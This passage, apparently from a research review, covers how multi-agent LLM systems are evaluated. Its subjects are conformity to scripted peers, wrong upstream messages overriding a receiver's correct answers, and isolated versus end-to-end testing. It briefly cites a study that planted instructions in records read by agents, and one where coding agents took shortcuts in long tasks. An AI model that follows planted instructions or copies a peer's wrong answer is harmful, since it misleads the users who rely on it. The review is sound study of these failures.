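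Layout had a subtler effect. Cho and colleagues presented groups of agreeing and disagreeing peers in five ways. The table shows the results on factual questions. The last column gives the correlation between whether the receiver changed its answer and the group's balance, which is the number of peers who agree with the receiver minus the number who disagree. A receiver that weighs the votes should change its answer less often when more peers agree with it, so the correlation should be negative.

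| What the receiver reads | Answers changed | Correlation with the group's balance |
|---|---|---|
| The number of agents behind each answer | 22% | −0.23 |
| The percentage of agents behind each answer | 22% | −0.37 |
| The names of the agents behind each answer | 21% | −0.23 |
| Each agent's answer on its own line | 21% | −0.14 |
| Each agent's answer with a reason | 30% | −0.07 |

The first four layouts carry nearly the same information and produced nearly the same average. But the receiver's changes followed the balance of votes much more closely when it read percentages than when it read separate lines. A tester who looked only at the average would miss that layout changed which groups the receiver followed. The last layout changes the form and also adds reasons. With reasons, the receiver changed its answer more often, and the balance of votes hardly mattered. Tests with one-line peers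 may therefore not show how a receiver would respond in real systems, where agents usually send reasons.

The order of peers also matters, though less predictably. In Cho and colleagues' experiments, receivers generally changed their answers more when the disagreeing peers came first. Shehata and Li found that GPT-5.4 succeeded in 37% of trials on the GAIA text when the prompt named Claude before GPT as auditors, and in 61% when it named GPT first. This was the largest gap among 18 such pairs, and it remained statistically significant after correction for the 18 comparisons. But in another 18 comparisons with three auditors, moving one auditor from first place to second changed accuracy by less than one point on average. Accuracy tended to fall when Claude came first and rise when either of the others did. A tester who tries only one order could therefore get a result that the reverse order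 would contradict.

The carrier of a message, such as an email, a text message or a database field, can also matter because the receiver may never open it. Peer messages pasted into a prompt always reach the model. In *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, Lia and Dipta (2026) studied agents that had to find messages themselves in a simulated set of nine apps. The messages came from invented people, not other agents. In 195 of the 206 scenarios, the researchers added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, and they recorded how often each planted message reached it. Without such a record, a tester could mistake an unread message for one the agent had read and rejected.

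Lia and Dipta planted one obstacle at a time and compared each run with the same task without it. For the strongest group of models, the most damaging obstacle was a message in which another person tried to change what the user had asked for. It made them fail 55% of the tasks they otherwise completed, a larger share than when an instruction was planted in a record and addressed to whoever read it. The two obstacles also asked for different actions, so the difference can't be attributed to the sender or the carrier alone. Still, it gives developers a reason to test an agent through the channel where its messages will arrive.

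### Scripted peers and live discussion

Shehata and Li defend the use of invented auditors. They point out that the receiver in a live system also sees its peers only as text that the software puts in its prompt. Writing that text by hand gives the receiver the same kind of input, removes accidental differences in wording, and makes it practical to run 22,500 trials. It also separates the effect of agreement from that of argument.

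This is a good defence of the test as a way to find causes. GPT-5.4 often reports a wrong answer when told that two auditors agree on it, and comparison with the other prompts shows that the claim of agreement causes this. The defence doesn't show that live auditors would agree on a wrong answer. Two real auditors with access to the logs might find the correct identifier, disagree, or explain their answer in a way that exposed the error. A script also leaves out continuing dialogue, the reasons agents give, and the ways agents come to depend on one another, as Qu and colleagues acknowledge about their own scripted peers.

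Some scripts try to include a history between the agents. *LLMs Can't Handle Peer Pressure* (2025) introduced KAIROS, a benchmark whose prompts contain the past answers of the receiver and its peers. It simulates growing trust by varying how often each peer agreed with the receiver in earlier rounds. This addresses the problem of a reviewing agent that has already approved five good drafts, but the tester still assembled the history. An earlier benchmark, BenchForm, from *Do as We Do, Not as You Think* (2025), also measures conformity. According to Qu and colleagues, it treats correct and wrong guidance from peers separately.

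Cho and colleagues used real answers from other agents. Five agents on the same model answered a question, and each then saw the other four answers and could revise its own. The setting was still partly scripted, because there was only one round of revision and the prompt in some conditions attached invented degrees to the peers.

On factual questions, the five agents were unanimous 13% of the time before they saw each other's answers and 56% of the time afterwards. The share of questions on which they were unanimous and correct rose from 4% to 18%. Unanimous answers were therefore no more reliable after the exchange than before it, since about a third were correct each time.

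The result improved when the messages always included reasons, put disagreeing answers first and described the peers as graduates. Just over half of the unanimous groups were then right. The reasons seem the most likely cause, although the experiment changed all three features together. If so, a script with one-line answers omits the most helpful part of a message. Agents that reasoned step by step without seeing any peers' messages agreed on only 28% of the questions, but about four-fifths of those unanimous answers were correct.

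Longer discussion can fail in a way that a scripted trial cannot detect. In *The Deliberative Illusion*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) broke ethical and news issues into separate facts, divided them among agents, and tracked which ones remained as the agents talked. The agents lost up to 72% of the facts critical to an issue, while their positions moved closer together. In a scripted trial, the tester decides what every peer says, so no fact can disappear because an agent failed to pass it on.

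Wan and colleagues also report that the agents' final positions stayed close to what the underlying models favoured from the start. In the scripted trials, by contrast, several receivers gave up their answers readily. The two results may both be right, because the tests differed. A tester can give scripted peers any view, while live agents on the same model may share a leaning before they exchange any messages. The tasks were also different, since many ethical issues have no agreed answer.

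None of the papers by Qu, Cho, or Shehata and Li and their co-authors compares scripted and live peers on the same questions. Such a comparison could start with five agents answering each question and giving their reasons. In the first condition, the receiver would read only the other four agents' answers, each on a single line. In the second, it would read their full messages, and in the third, the agents would discuss the question. Comparing the first two conditions would show the effect of the reasoning, and comparing the second and third would show the effect of the replies. The agents' own mistakes would determine how often the group was wrong.

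## Experiments that replay and edit real messages

An isolated test can also replay real messages, as Gong and colleagues did in the study that supplied the Birmingham question. This let them show an upstream agent's message unchanged, hide it, reverse its conclusion or relabel its source while keeping the question and documents the same.

The 750 questions come from five benchmarks. BIRD questions require a database query. Questions in HotpotQA, 2Wiki and MuSiQue (the source of the Birmingham question) require facts from several passages, and DROP tests close reading of a paragraph. In the main experiments, gpt-4o-mini wrote all the messages. It answered 61% of the questions wrong in BIRD, 50% in HotpotQA, 44% in MuSiQue, 18% in DROP and 13% in 2Wiki. None of these errors were planted. The receivers were gpt-4o-mini, deepseek-v3.2, kimi-k2.6, glm-5 and qwen3.6-plus, which gives 25 cells,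 each with one receiver and one benchmark.

### The value of a message

Each receiver answered every question under four conditions. It either had its own evidence (the source passages or, for BIRD, a description of the database) or did not, and the prompt either showed or hid the upstream message. Gong and colleagues define the value of the message as:

τ = accuracy with the message shown − accuracy with the message hidden

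They calculate τ separately for receivers with and without evidence. The difference between the two measures how much the evidence reduces the message's value:

Γ = τ without evidence − τ with evidence

The table gives the results for gpt-4o-mini as the receiver. Accuracy is in percent, τ and Γ are in percentage points, and some differences are off by 0.1 because of rounding.

| Benchmark | No evidence: hidden | No evidence: shown | τ | Evidence: hidden | Evidence: shown | τ | Γ |
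|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BIRD | 4.7 | 31.3 | +26.7 | 38.7 | 40.0 | +1.3 | +25.3 |
| MuSiQue | 14.6 | 52.5 | +37.9 | 46.2 | 53.9 | +7.7 | +30.2 |
| 2Wiki | 25.7 | 72.3 | +46.6 | 52.4 | 74.1 | +21.8 | +24.8 |
| HotpotQA | 33.1 | 67.4 | +34.3 | 72.9 | 67.2 | −5.7 | +40.0 |
| DROP | 14.2 | 86.0 | +71.8 | 63.6 | 86.8 | +23.2 | +48.6 |

Γ was positive in all 25 cells. Gong and colleagues treat this as a check on their design, not a discovery, because a model without access to the database answers only 4.7% of the queries correctly on its own, so copying a draft can't lower its accuracy much. The sign of τ is more informative. On HotpotQA, the same drafts raised the score of a receiver without documents by 34.3 points and lowered the score of one with documents by 5.7 points. A tester who left the documents out of the prompt would conclude that the drafts help, even if the reviewing agent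 in the real system has the documents and does worse with the drafts.

According to a classic result in decision theory, extra information can't hurt a decision-maker who is free to ignore it. A negative τ means the receiver failed to ignore messages that made it do worse.

Averaged over all 25 cells, τ with evidence was −0.6 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.1 to +3.3. The messages had large effects on individual answers, but the help from correct drafts and the harm from wrong ones nearly cancelled out. Cells ranged from −12.7 points for glm-5 on BIRD to +23.2 for gpt-4o-mini on DROP, and the average without DROP is about −2.7. The average also depends on which upstream agent writes the drafts. On MuSiQue, gpt-4o-mini gained 29.3 points from drafts written by gpt-5.4, compared with 7.7 points from drafts written by gpt-4o-mini.

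### Ninety-two wrong drafts

The BIRD results show how τ arises from individual questions. gpt-4o-mini wrote wrong drafts for 92 of the 150 questions, and the same model then acted as receiver, with the database description in its prompt. It answered 6 of the 92 questions correctly whether or not it saw the draft, and 75 wrongly either way. It answered the other 11 correctly only when the draft was hidden. There were no questions that it answered correctly only when the draft was shown. Its accuracy was therefore 17/92, or 18.5%, without the drafts and 6/92, or 6.5%, with them:

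τ = (6 − 17) / 92 = −12.0 points

Removing the drafts should then recover 12.0 points, but Gong and colleagues report a gain of 10.9 points on these 92 questions. That is 10/92, one question fewer, and they don't explain the difference. They estimated the gain by resampling the questions 10,000 times, but this would add only a few hundredths of a point of random error. The most likely explanation is that the two figures come from separate runs. The paper gives gpt-4o-mini's accuracy on all 150 BIRD questions without a message as 38.7% in one place and 43.3% in another, a difference of seven questions, and describes the second figure as coming from an independent run. Another breakdown of the 92 questions implies only 8 overrides. Wrong drafts did harm whichever count is used, but the exact number of overrides is uncertain by a few questions.

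### Overrides and copied answers

Across the 25 cells, receivers with evidence could solve 2,667 questions alone, counting each question once per receiver. The message overrode 297 of those correct answers (11.1%). The rate ranged from 1.5% for gpt-4o-mini on 2Wiki to 32% (24 of 75) for kimi-k2.6 on BIRD.

These rates understate the danger of a wrong draft because they also count questions for which the draft was correct. gpt-4o-mini's override rate on BIRD is 20.7% (12 of 58). But of the 92 questions with wrong drafts, it could solve only 17 on its own, and it got 11 of those (65%) wrong after seeing the draft. The abstract gives 32% as the highest rate at which incorrect messages changed correct answers. The 75 questions behind that figure almost certainly include some with correct drafts, so the rate for wrong drafts alone is probably higher. To predict overrides, a developer needs to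 combine the rate for wrong drafts with the error rate of their own upstream agent.

When a message overrode a correct answer, the receiver usually copied the message's error. Gong and colleagues checked all 82 overrides in five cells, and in 77 of them (94%) the receiver gave the upstream agent's specific wrong answer. They call this answer substitution. A receiver merely confused by extra text would have made more varied errors. The check counted partial matches as copies, but in another set of 51 overrides, 45 matched the upstream answer exactly. Neither set included BIRD, the benchmark with the highest override rates.

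Gong and colleagues also read the reasoning behind 60 overrides by deepseek-v3.2 and kimi-k2.6. In nearly all of them, the receiver cited relevant evidence before giving the wrong answer. When asked whether Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter is from the US, for example, deepseek-v3.2 wrote that Richter was born in Connecticut and that its teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then chose Wang "for consistency". The researchers conclude that receivers do engage with their evidence, but their standard for this is loose, since the Birmingham answer met it despite leaving out the decisive cup win.

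### Features a synthetic message would need

Gong and colleagues changed features of real messages to find out why receivers follow wrong messages. They were not testing whether synthetic messages can replace real ones, so what follows about synthetic tests is inferred from their results. If changing a feature does not affect the number of overrides, a synthetic message can probably leave it out.

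A message's conclusion clearly affects accuracy. In one experiment, another model, qwen3.7-max, rewrote each message to reach the opposite verdict. Making a correct conclusion wrong lowered accuracy in all 11 cells tested, and correcting a wrong one raised it in all 11. However, the rewrites also changed much of the reasoning. They kept 60% to 73% of the original wording, and on BIRD they kept only half of the names, numbers and quoted phrases.

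A second set of edits changed only the answer line and at most one sentence that stated the conclusion. The table shows how many correct answers became wrong after these edits.

| Receiver | MuSiQue | HotpotQA | BIRD |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 12 of 48 | 9 of 81 | 1 of 33 |
| deepseek-v3.2 | 13 of 51 | 10 of 80 | 0 of 38 |
| kimi-k2.6 | 3 of 49 | 2 of 83 | 0 of 42 |

Four of the nine results are statistically significant, all for gpt-4o-mini and deepseek-v3.2 on MuSiQue and HotpotQA. A wrong conclusion can therefore mislead a receiver even when the reasoning above it still supports the correct answer. On BIRD, changing the conclusion changed only one answer in 113, but real wrong drafts had led gpt-4o-mini to answer incorrectly on 11 of the 17 questions it could get right alone. The two sets of questions differ because the small edits started from correct drafts. Still, a tester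 who made wrong BIRD drafts by changing the last line would probably conclude that the receiver was much safer than it is. Synthetic wrong drafts for this kind of task seem to need reasoning that leads to the wrong query.

Meng, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Circuits behind Multi-agent Echo Chambers*, also found that the supporting content matters more than the stated answer. In their synthetic task, several agents share a passage that supports a wrong answer, while another has evidence for the right one. The receiver, Gemma-3-4B, reached 89.7% accuracy with the whole message, 90.1% with only its facts and reasoning, and 52.2% with only its suggested answer. Errors spread similarly, with facts and reasoning leading the receiver to give up correct answers and a suggested answer alone leaving its accuracy unchanged. Gemma-3-4B is a small model, and the message gave it facts that it lacked.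 Bare answers can still strongly influence a model in other settings, as they did when scripted peers unanimously gave one letter.

The source label mattered much less. Gong and colleagues presented the same wrong HotpotQA drafts as a teammate's work, as the output of an unverified tool, or with no source. In a fourth version, they kept the teammate label and added that the evidence takes precedence over the draft. Across the four versions, gpt-4o-mini lost 16 to 18 of 64 correct answers, compared with 1 when the draft was hidden. deepseek-v3.2 lost 7 to 10 of 64, and kimi-k2.6 lost 3 to 6 of 70. None of the differences between versions was significant, though samples of this size could miss a modest effect. For a single draft that includes reasons, a tester probably doesn't need to match the label exactly.

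The label may matter more when several agents agree. Gong and colleagues tested labels with only one sender, so their result doesn't rule this out. *Not Just RLHF*, by Kumarappan and Mujoo, reports that correct answers flip at rates of 44% to 98%, depending on how the channel is framed and how strong the consensus is. The paper reports the same pattern in base models, which have not yet been trained on human feedback (RLHF).

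The timing of the message also made little difference. In one control, the receiver first answered from the evidence and then saw the message. On all four question-answering benchmarks, correct messages still helped, and answering first did not protect the receiver from wrong messages. This gives some support to scripted-peer tests that ask for an answer before showing the peers' views, since the order alone probably doesn't explain their results.

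A final control tested whether a second look at a question is enough to change the answer. On 400 HotpotQA questions, gpt-4o-mini did the same two-step review once with the message and once with a placeholder. It got 34 questions right only with the placeholder and 14 right only with the message. The 34 questions it got wrong with the message all had wrong drafts, so a random change of mind can't account for those errors.

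### Edited errors compared with real errors

The experiments with reversed conclusions also allow a rough comparison between real and edited errors. In the table, the real errors are the upstream agent's own, and the edited errors come from correct drafts that qwen3.7-max rewrote to reach a wrong conclusion. The figures are average scores out of 100, first without the message and then with it.

| Benchmark | Real errors | Edited errors |
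|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 57.4 → 37.0 (100 questions) | 90.8 → 57.0 (100 questions) |
| MuSiQue | 11.0 → 8.0 (70 questions) | 68.2 → 50.9 (90 questions) |
| 2Wiki | 17.1 → 18.5 (16 questions) | 54.0 → 10.6 (104 questions) |

The edited errors lowered the score by more points on every benchmark. On HotpotQA and MuSiQue, this is largely because questions the upstream agent gets wrong tend to be hard for the receiver too, so the receiver had fewer correct answers for a real error to override. As a share of the score without a message, the losses were almost the same, at 36% for real errors and 37% for edited ones on HotpotQA, and 27% and 25% on MuSiQue. On 2Wiki, the edited errors reduced the score by 80% and the real ones did not reduce it, but 16 questions are too few to support a firm conclusion.

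For other receivers, edited errors appear to have been more persuasive than real ones. In the test of step-by-step reasoning, injected errors on HotpotQA overrode 45% of deepseek-v3.2's correct answers and 15% of kimi-k2.6's when the models were not asked to reason. In the test of source labels, real wrong drafts overrode about 16% and 4%, respectively. These experiments used different questions, so the gap is only suggestive. It could arise because the editing model saw the evidence and was told to make the reasoning fit the wrong answer, while an agent that makes an unintended mistake has no such help. If so, edited errors would overstate how often these receivers fail.

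Injected errors can also make a remedy look better than it is. Besides the contrast for deepseek-v3.2 described earlier, step-by-step reasoning cut kimi-k2.6's override rate on injected HotpotQA errors from 15% to 1%, but changed its rate on real errors by no more than two percentage points. With step-by-step reasoning, gpt-5.4's override rate on real errors rose from 15% to 32%, but the increase was not statistically significant.

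Gong and colleagues checked their edits with an independent model, which judged that 93.8% of the 750 rewritten messages were coherent, cited specific facts and showed no trace of rewriting. This doesn't show that an upstream agent would have made the same mistakes. Real errors are often answers to a slightly different question. When asked for the spouse of the leading lady in *Gone With the Wind* without seeing the draft, deepseek-v3.2 named Laurence Olivier, the husband of the actress Vivien Leigh. The draft said Rhett Butler, and when it was included in the prompt, the receiver interpreted the question as being about the character. The Birmingham draft had likewise answered a question about league matches. A randomly chosen wrong name would not suggest a misreading that the receiver could adopt.

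*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (2025) makes a similar distinction for a single model's reasoning. It measures how well a model corrects errors inserted by a program separately from how well it corrects errors that a trained model made, because a model that corrects one kind may not correct the other.

### Why a wrong message can help

A real message with a wrong answer can still improve the receiver's answer. In the HotpotQA control with 400 questions, gpt-4o-mini got 14 questions right only with the message, and 5 of those had wrong drafts.

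The effect was larger when kimi-k2.6 wrote the MuSiQue drafts. It answered 87 questions wrongly, yet its messages raised the receiver's average score on those questions by 10.5 points. Gong and colleagues split these questions by whether the receiver could solve them alone. On the 18 it could solve, the messages lowered its score by 22.8 points, and on the other 69 they raised it by 19.1. The split exaggerates this contrast, because the receiver had little room to improve on questions it already got right and little room to get worse on the others. In 86% of the 22 cases where a wrong message helped, the correct answer appeared somewhere in kimi-k2.6's reasoning. The model had looked up the right facts but drawn the wrong conclusion, which suggests that the messages helped because the receiver could use those facts. Kimi-k2.6's reasoning also gave the receiver more to use, averaging 1,640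 characters compared with about 400 for gpt-4o-mini.

In *Wrong but Useful*, Yang, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) studied this effect with several messages at once. Five solvers with different roles each wrote a message about a science or mathematics problem, and a receiver called the integrator read all five and gave a final answer. The researchers saved the messages, then ran the integrator with the full set and with each message removed in turn. A message's value is the integrator's chance of success with all five messages minus its chance without that one. This is τ for one message, given the other four.

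One problem is to find the greatest possible reduction in thickness when rollers with a diameter of 450 mm cold-roll a slab at a bite angle of 10 degrees. All five messages gave wrong answers. One gave 1.73 mm but contained the formula R tan² α, where R is the radius of the rollers and α is the angle. With R = 225 mm, this formula gives 7.00 mm, which is within the accepted range. In new runs, the integrator was right in 13 of 40 trials with all five messages and in none of 20 without the message containing the formula. When a different message, which gave 39.67 mm, was removed instead, the integrator was right in 19 of 20. Yang and colleagues chose this case because it shows both effects clearly, so it isn't typical. It also can't prove that the formula made the difference, because the rest of the message was removed with it.

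Their broader test began with 73 wrong messages that had seemed to help Gemma, the receiver in the example, in the first set of runs. Selecting messages this way includes some that helped only by chance, so they ran 20 new trials for each. By their statistical test, 34 of the 73 helped again, compared with an expected maximum of 11 to 21 false confirmations, depending on the calculation. In a separate experiment, keeping messages that had helped before raised the integrator's success by 25.5 points compared with removing them, and by 20.0 points compared with replacing them with neutral text of the same word count. The benefit therefore came mostly from the messages' content. Unlike in kimi-k2.6's case, the messages rarely contained the correct answer. An automatic check, which makes mistakes, found it in the reasoning of only 6 of the 73.

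The result is narrower than the title suggests and depends heavily on the benchmark. Without SciBench, one of the five benchmarks, the number of confirmed messages falls below the most cautious estimate of false confirmations. Yang and colleagues found little evidence of the effect with a second model, gpt-oss-120b. Their solvers had to state an answer before reasoning. In a separate experiment with the order reversed, the share of wrong answers fell from 52.0% to 32.5%, so useful errors may be rarer in systems whose agents reason first. On average, a wrong message raised Gemma's accuracy by only 0.43 points, because the helpful and harmful effects largely cancelled out.

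A synthetic message that contains only a wrong answer has none of these useful steps, so a test that uses it can measure how much a wrong message harms the receiver but not how much it helps. The message may also lack the argument that makes a real error convincing. Such a test could therefore overstate the harm on questions that the receiver can't solve alone and understate it on questions that it can. Writing realistic wrong messages that help would be difficult, since none of the simple predictors that Yang and colleagues tried could identify the useful ones in advance. A message's value also changed with the other messages in the set, so a value measured in one set may not hold in another.

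### Warnings, removal and replacement

Gong and colleagues also used replayed messages to compare ways to protect the receiver. A general warning that the message might contain errors helped a little. A warning that named the wrong answer and the evidence against it helped most, while one that named an invented conflict did not improve performance. The most helpful warning requires someone to have found the error already, so its result is an upper limit on what a real warning system could achieve.

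Removing the message has the same problem. On BIRD, removal gained 10.9 points when the draft was wrong but lost 20.7 when it was correct. Suppose that an error detector flags drafts for removal and that a share p of the flagged drafts are really wrong. Removal pays off if

p × 10.9 > (1 − p) × 20.7

which requires p to be at least about 66%. On 2Wiki, where removal gained 1.7 points with wrong drafts and lost 25.4 with correct ones, the threshold is about 94%. These thresholds assume that flagged drafts are typical of their kind.

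Gong and colleagues used gemini-2.5-pro as the detector. On BIRD, 92% of the drafts it flagged were wrong, and removing them raised the system's accuracy from 40.0% to 46.0%. On 2Wiki, only 35% of the flagged drafts were wrong, and removing them lowered accuracy from 74.2% to 73.0%. Both changes are in the direction the thresholds predict, though the confidence intervals overlap widely. The upstream agent was wrong so rarely on 2Wiki that most of the drafts the detector flagged were correct. A tester who tried the detector on a set made up mostly of wrong drafts would not have seen this problem.

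Replacing the receiver as well as removing the message worked better, with a total gain of 21.7 points on the 92 BIRD questions with wrong drafts. The new model didn't have to come from another company, since gpt-4.1-mini, which was about as accurate as gpt-4o-mini overall, gained 17.4 points. One reason may be that gpt-4o-mini had written the wrong drafts, so it had already failed these questions once and another model of similar ability had a better chance on them. Results from a system whose sender and receiver run on the same model may therefore not apply to one that uses different models.

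### One handoff, with good evidence and no reply

The receivers in these experiments had better evidence than many agents get in practice. Gong and colleagues gave them the passages that contain the answer, or a complete description of the database. In a real system, a search tool might miss the passage on Birmingham's cup win. Without that passage, the reviewing agent could not have answered correctly alone, so its mistake would not count as an override. The researchers leave open how often overrides would occur with imperfect evidence.

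Every task also had a short answer or a query that a program could score. The measure of overrides doesn't capture cases where an agent reviewing a plan or a long report accepts one wrong claim and rejects another. Some cells were very small, with only 16 wrong drafts on 2Wiki, 22 on DROP, and between 8 and 15 usable MuSiQue questions per receiver in the test of source labels. The main upstream agent, gpt-4o-mini, dates from 2024. A newer one, gpt-5.4, answered 84.5% of the HotpotQA questions correctly, compared with 50% for gpt-4o-mini. Its drafts still overrode some correct answers, but fewer than gpt-4o-mini's did.

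The main experiments cover a single handoff. In a pilot with 30 HotpotQA questions, one agent answered, a second reviewed the answer and a third made the final decision. The third attributed its answer to the upstream message in 7 of 16 cases. This suggests that messages still have influence in a longer chain, but it doesn't show whether errors grow or shrink along the way. *TeamGym* (2026) extends the replay method to recorded transcripts of whole teams. It changes parts of a transcript and compares the effects on the final decision. The other participants do not run again, so they can't reply, and neither can the upstream agent in Gong and colleagues' experiments.

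## The same agent tested alone and inside the whole system

A more direct check than replaying messages is to score one stage twice, first with a gold (known correct) input and then with the earlier stages' actual output. If the scores agree, the isolated test was a good guide to that stage's performance. If they differ, the cause may be the inputs or anything else that changed between the two runs.

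### Recorded conversations and real ones

Researchers ran into this problem before language model agents existed. Benchmarks for conversational question answering used recorded conversations in which one person asked questions about a text and another answered. At the fifth question, a model received the first four questions with the human's correct answers, even if it had answered all four wrong. In *Ditch the Gold Standard* (2022), Li, Gao and colleagues had people converse with the models directly and judge their answers. These conversations differed sharply from the recorded ones, and the models ranked in a different order than they had when given the human's answers.

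Keeping the recorded questions and putting the model's own answers into the history would take less work, but a recorded question may depend on an answer that the model never gave. For example, if the human answer was Birmingham City's cup win in 2010 and the next question is "Who scored in it?", a model that had answered with the 2005 league match would now be asked about a different game. Li, Gao and colleagues rewrote questions to account for the model's own answers, which brought the automatic scores closer to human judgments. Recorded handoffs have the same problem when the receiver changes.

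### Gold inputs for each stage of a research agent

Guo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *ADRA-Bank*, wrote the two kinds of test as formulas. Their benchmark is for agents that search the academic literature and write a report. They divide such an agent into a planner π, a retriever ρ that finds sources, and a reasoner σ that writes the report. Each of the 200 questions comes from a published paper. For each one, experts prepared a correct plan t′, a set of correct sources e′, and 15 to 20 claims labelled true or false, which serve to check the report. If q is the question, the two modes are:

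| Stage | End-to-end mode | Isolated mode |
|---|---|---|
| Plan | t = π(q) | t = π(q) |
| Sources | e = ρ(q, t) | e = ρ(q, t′) |
| Report | r = σ(q, t, e) | r = σ(q, t′, e′) |

The full formulas also include the retriever's document collection, tools and budget, which are the same in both modes. The planner's formula doesn't change because no stage comes before it. For the retriever, the difference between the two scores is how much a bad plan lowers its score. For the reasoner, it is how much a bad plan and bad sources together lower its score, and separating the two effects would require a third run with only one of them corrected.

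The table shows the accuracy of the reports, in percent, for questions based on research papers and on review papers.

| Company | Research papers: end-to-end | Research papers: gold inputs | Review papers: end-to-end | Review papers: gold inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 61.4 | 85.1 | 57.0 | 59.7 |
| Google | 61.7 | 69.1 | 58.2 | 87.2 |
| Perplexity | 44.6 | 83.9 | 44.7 | 62.6 |
| xAI | 32.6 | 82.9 | 30.3 | 54.4 |

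Scores were higher with gold inputs in every case, by 3 to 50 points. Gold inputs also hid most of the differences between companies. Averaged over both kinds of paper, the best and worst scores were about 29 points apart end to end and about 9 points apart with gold inputs.

However, the end-to-end scores come from finished research products, such as OpenAI's o3-deep-research, while the isolated scores come from bare models made by the same companies, such as o3. A product has its own instructions, search tools and limits, and may not run on the same model. Guo and colleagues also left the retriever out of the isolated experiments. Their formulas describe a like-for-like comparison, but because of these differences the experiments can't show how much of the gap comes from bad inputs.

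The gold inputs also made some questions unusually easy. For a research paper, the correct source is the paper itself, so the model was given the same text from which experts took the claims for checking its report. For a review paper, the correct sources are the works in its bibliography. The products found the right research paper 62% to 76% of the time but scored below 4% for accuracy on the bibliographies. If missing sources explained the gaps, the gaps should be larger for review papers, but only Google's was. Access to the text behind the claims probably explains much of the gap for the other three companies, but Google's different pattern is harder to explain.

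### Restoring correct inputs in a neuroscience pipeline

*A case study of evaluating AI agents on a neuroscience data-to-discovery pipeline* (Horstmann, Lin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a real comparison because it tests the same coding agents in both settings. The agents were asked to write software for an experiment on fruit flies in which experimenters used light to alter the activity of chosen neurons. The software had to determine from video whether this changed how long each leg stayed on the ground.

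The work has seven stages. The software tracks each fly's body, puts the tracks into common coordinates, locates 21 points on each fly, calculates features of its behaviour, identifies when it is walking, divides leg movements into steps, and runs the final statistical comparison. In the single-stage tests, an agent wrote the code for one stage. In the main end-to-end test, it received the instructions for all seven stages and wrote the whole pipeline.

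The researchers then replaced some intermediate results with correct ones in the pipelines that the agents had written end to end. In one version, they corrected only the body tracking, and in another they corrected everything the final stage received. The table gives the average score on the final stage over three trials, where 1 is a pass.

| Agent | Final stage alone | End-to-end | End-to-end, correct body tracking | End-to-end, all inputs correct |
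|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.467 | 0.533 | 0.933 |
| Codex with GPT-5.4 | 0.733 | 0.300 | 0.333 | 0.833 |

The last column lets us split the gap in two. The end-to-end score and the score with all inputs correct come from the same code, so the difference between them is due to the inputs. The difference between the score with all inputs correct and the score for the stage alone reflects how well the agent wrote that stage as part of a much longer job.

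Correct inputs closed the gap completely for Codex, whose score of 0.833 was slightly above its score on the stage alone. Claude Code recovered about 87% of its loss but stayed below 1.000, and Horstmann and colleagues conclude that its final stage had weaknesses of its own. The evidence for this is weak because the average, spread and pass marks are consistent with two perfect trials and one that scored 0.8, so the contrast between the agents may rest on one trial. Codex's scores on the stage alone also varied widely. It is safer to conclude that bad inputs caused most of the loss for both agents.

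Body tracking was the weakest stage by far. Both agents failed it in every trial, with scores of about 0.02, even when it was their only task. Correcting it hardly improved the final result, because the agents' code for later stages was still faulty. With correct body tracking, for example, the stage that divides leg movements into steps scored only 0.247 for Claude Code and 0.300 for Codex. A developer who tested each stage alone would naturally fix body tracking first, because isolated scores can identify a broken component without showing how much repairing it would improve the system.

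Bad inputs don't explain every drop in score. The researchers scored the stage that locates points on the fly using separate test data, so errors in earlier stages couldn't affect it. Claude Code's score still fell from 1.376 alone to 0.702 end to end, and Codex's fell from 1.355 to 0.247. In the six end-to-end trials with full instructions, nearly half of the model files for this stage and the walking stage didn't follow the required interface and couldn't be evaluated. The agents also took shortcuts. Codex left out data augmentation (creating extra training examples), which it had used in every single-stage trial. The agents had done better work from the same written instructions when they had only one stage to write.

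The results may not fully apply to multi-agent systems because one agent did all seven stages, and the "upstream" outputs were its own earlier work. If a different agent handled each stage, each would have less to keep track of and the losses from workload might shrink, but handoffs could introduce misunderstandings that a single agent would avoid. The final stage was also a statistical program, which will process absurd measurements unless somebody has written a check for them, whereas an agent reviewing a draft might notice that something is wrong.

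### When the entry point agreed with the whole

A partial test of a medical system called MDIA gave about the same score as the full test. In *MDIA*, Cruz and Rey-Blanco (2026) describe the system, which their company, TietAI, built. An intake agent gathers evidence with 14 medical tools. A router then chooses a specialist or general reasoning agent, another agent writes the response, and a verifier checks it. They evaluated the system on HealthBench Professional, a set of 525 cases from clinicians' conversations. Another language model graded the responses against written criteria.

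Up to version 1.0.41, their evaluation software had called only the intake agent. Version 1.0.50 was the first that they evaluated as a complete workflow. The average score, from 0 to 1, barely changed under one grader and rose under the other:

| Grader | Intake agent only, version 1.0.41 | Full workflow, version 1.0.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.6744 | 0.6771 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.5775 | 0.6166 |

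Cruz and Rey-Blanco take the Gemini result as evidence that the full workflow performs at least as well as the intake agent alone. It could equally mean that the other agents added almost nothing. With GPT-5.4, the full workflow scored 3.9 points higher, but each score has a standard error of about 2.3 points, so if the two runs were independent, the gain would be only about 1.2 times its standard error. Comparing the two versions case by case would give a more precise estimate. Cruz and Rey-Blanco also changed the search instructions and the citation format between versions, so the difference can't be attributed to the extra agents alone.

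Equal averages can also hide changes that cancel out, so they are weak evidence that two systems behave alike. Under the Gemini grader, for example, the full workflow scored 5.8 points higher than version 1.0.40 on difficult cases and 2.6 points lower on typical ones. Both differences are within the expected noise, so they may mean nothing.

Testing only the entry point also appears to have led to a mistake about what improved the system. Cruz and Rey-Blanco credit the specialty router with a gain of 3.1 points in an early version, but they also report that the evaluations of that version ran only the intake agent. The gain must therefore have come from another change or from chance. Testers can avoid this error by recording which agents ran in each trial.

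The conversation history made a larger difference than the rest of the workflow. In 115 of the 525 cases, the user had asked a follow-up question, but the usual evaluation method gave the agent only the last message. An agent might receive "now give me a table" with nothing to show what the table should contain. Passing on the whole conversation raised version 1.0.40's score from 0.594 to 0.660 under the Gemini grader. The other 410 cases gave the agent identical input either way, so the affected cases must have improved by about 0.30 on average. The effect was nearly the same under the GPT-5.4 grader. An isolated test can therefore produce a badly misleading score because of how the tester assembles the input, even when every message is real.

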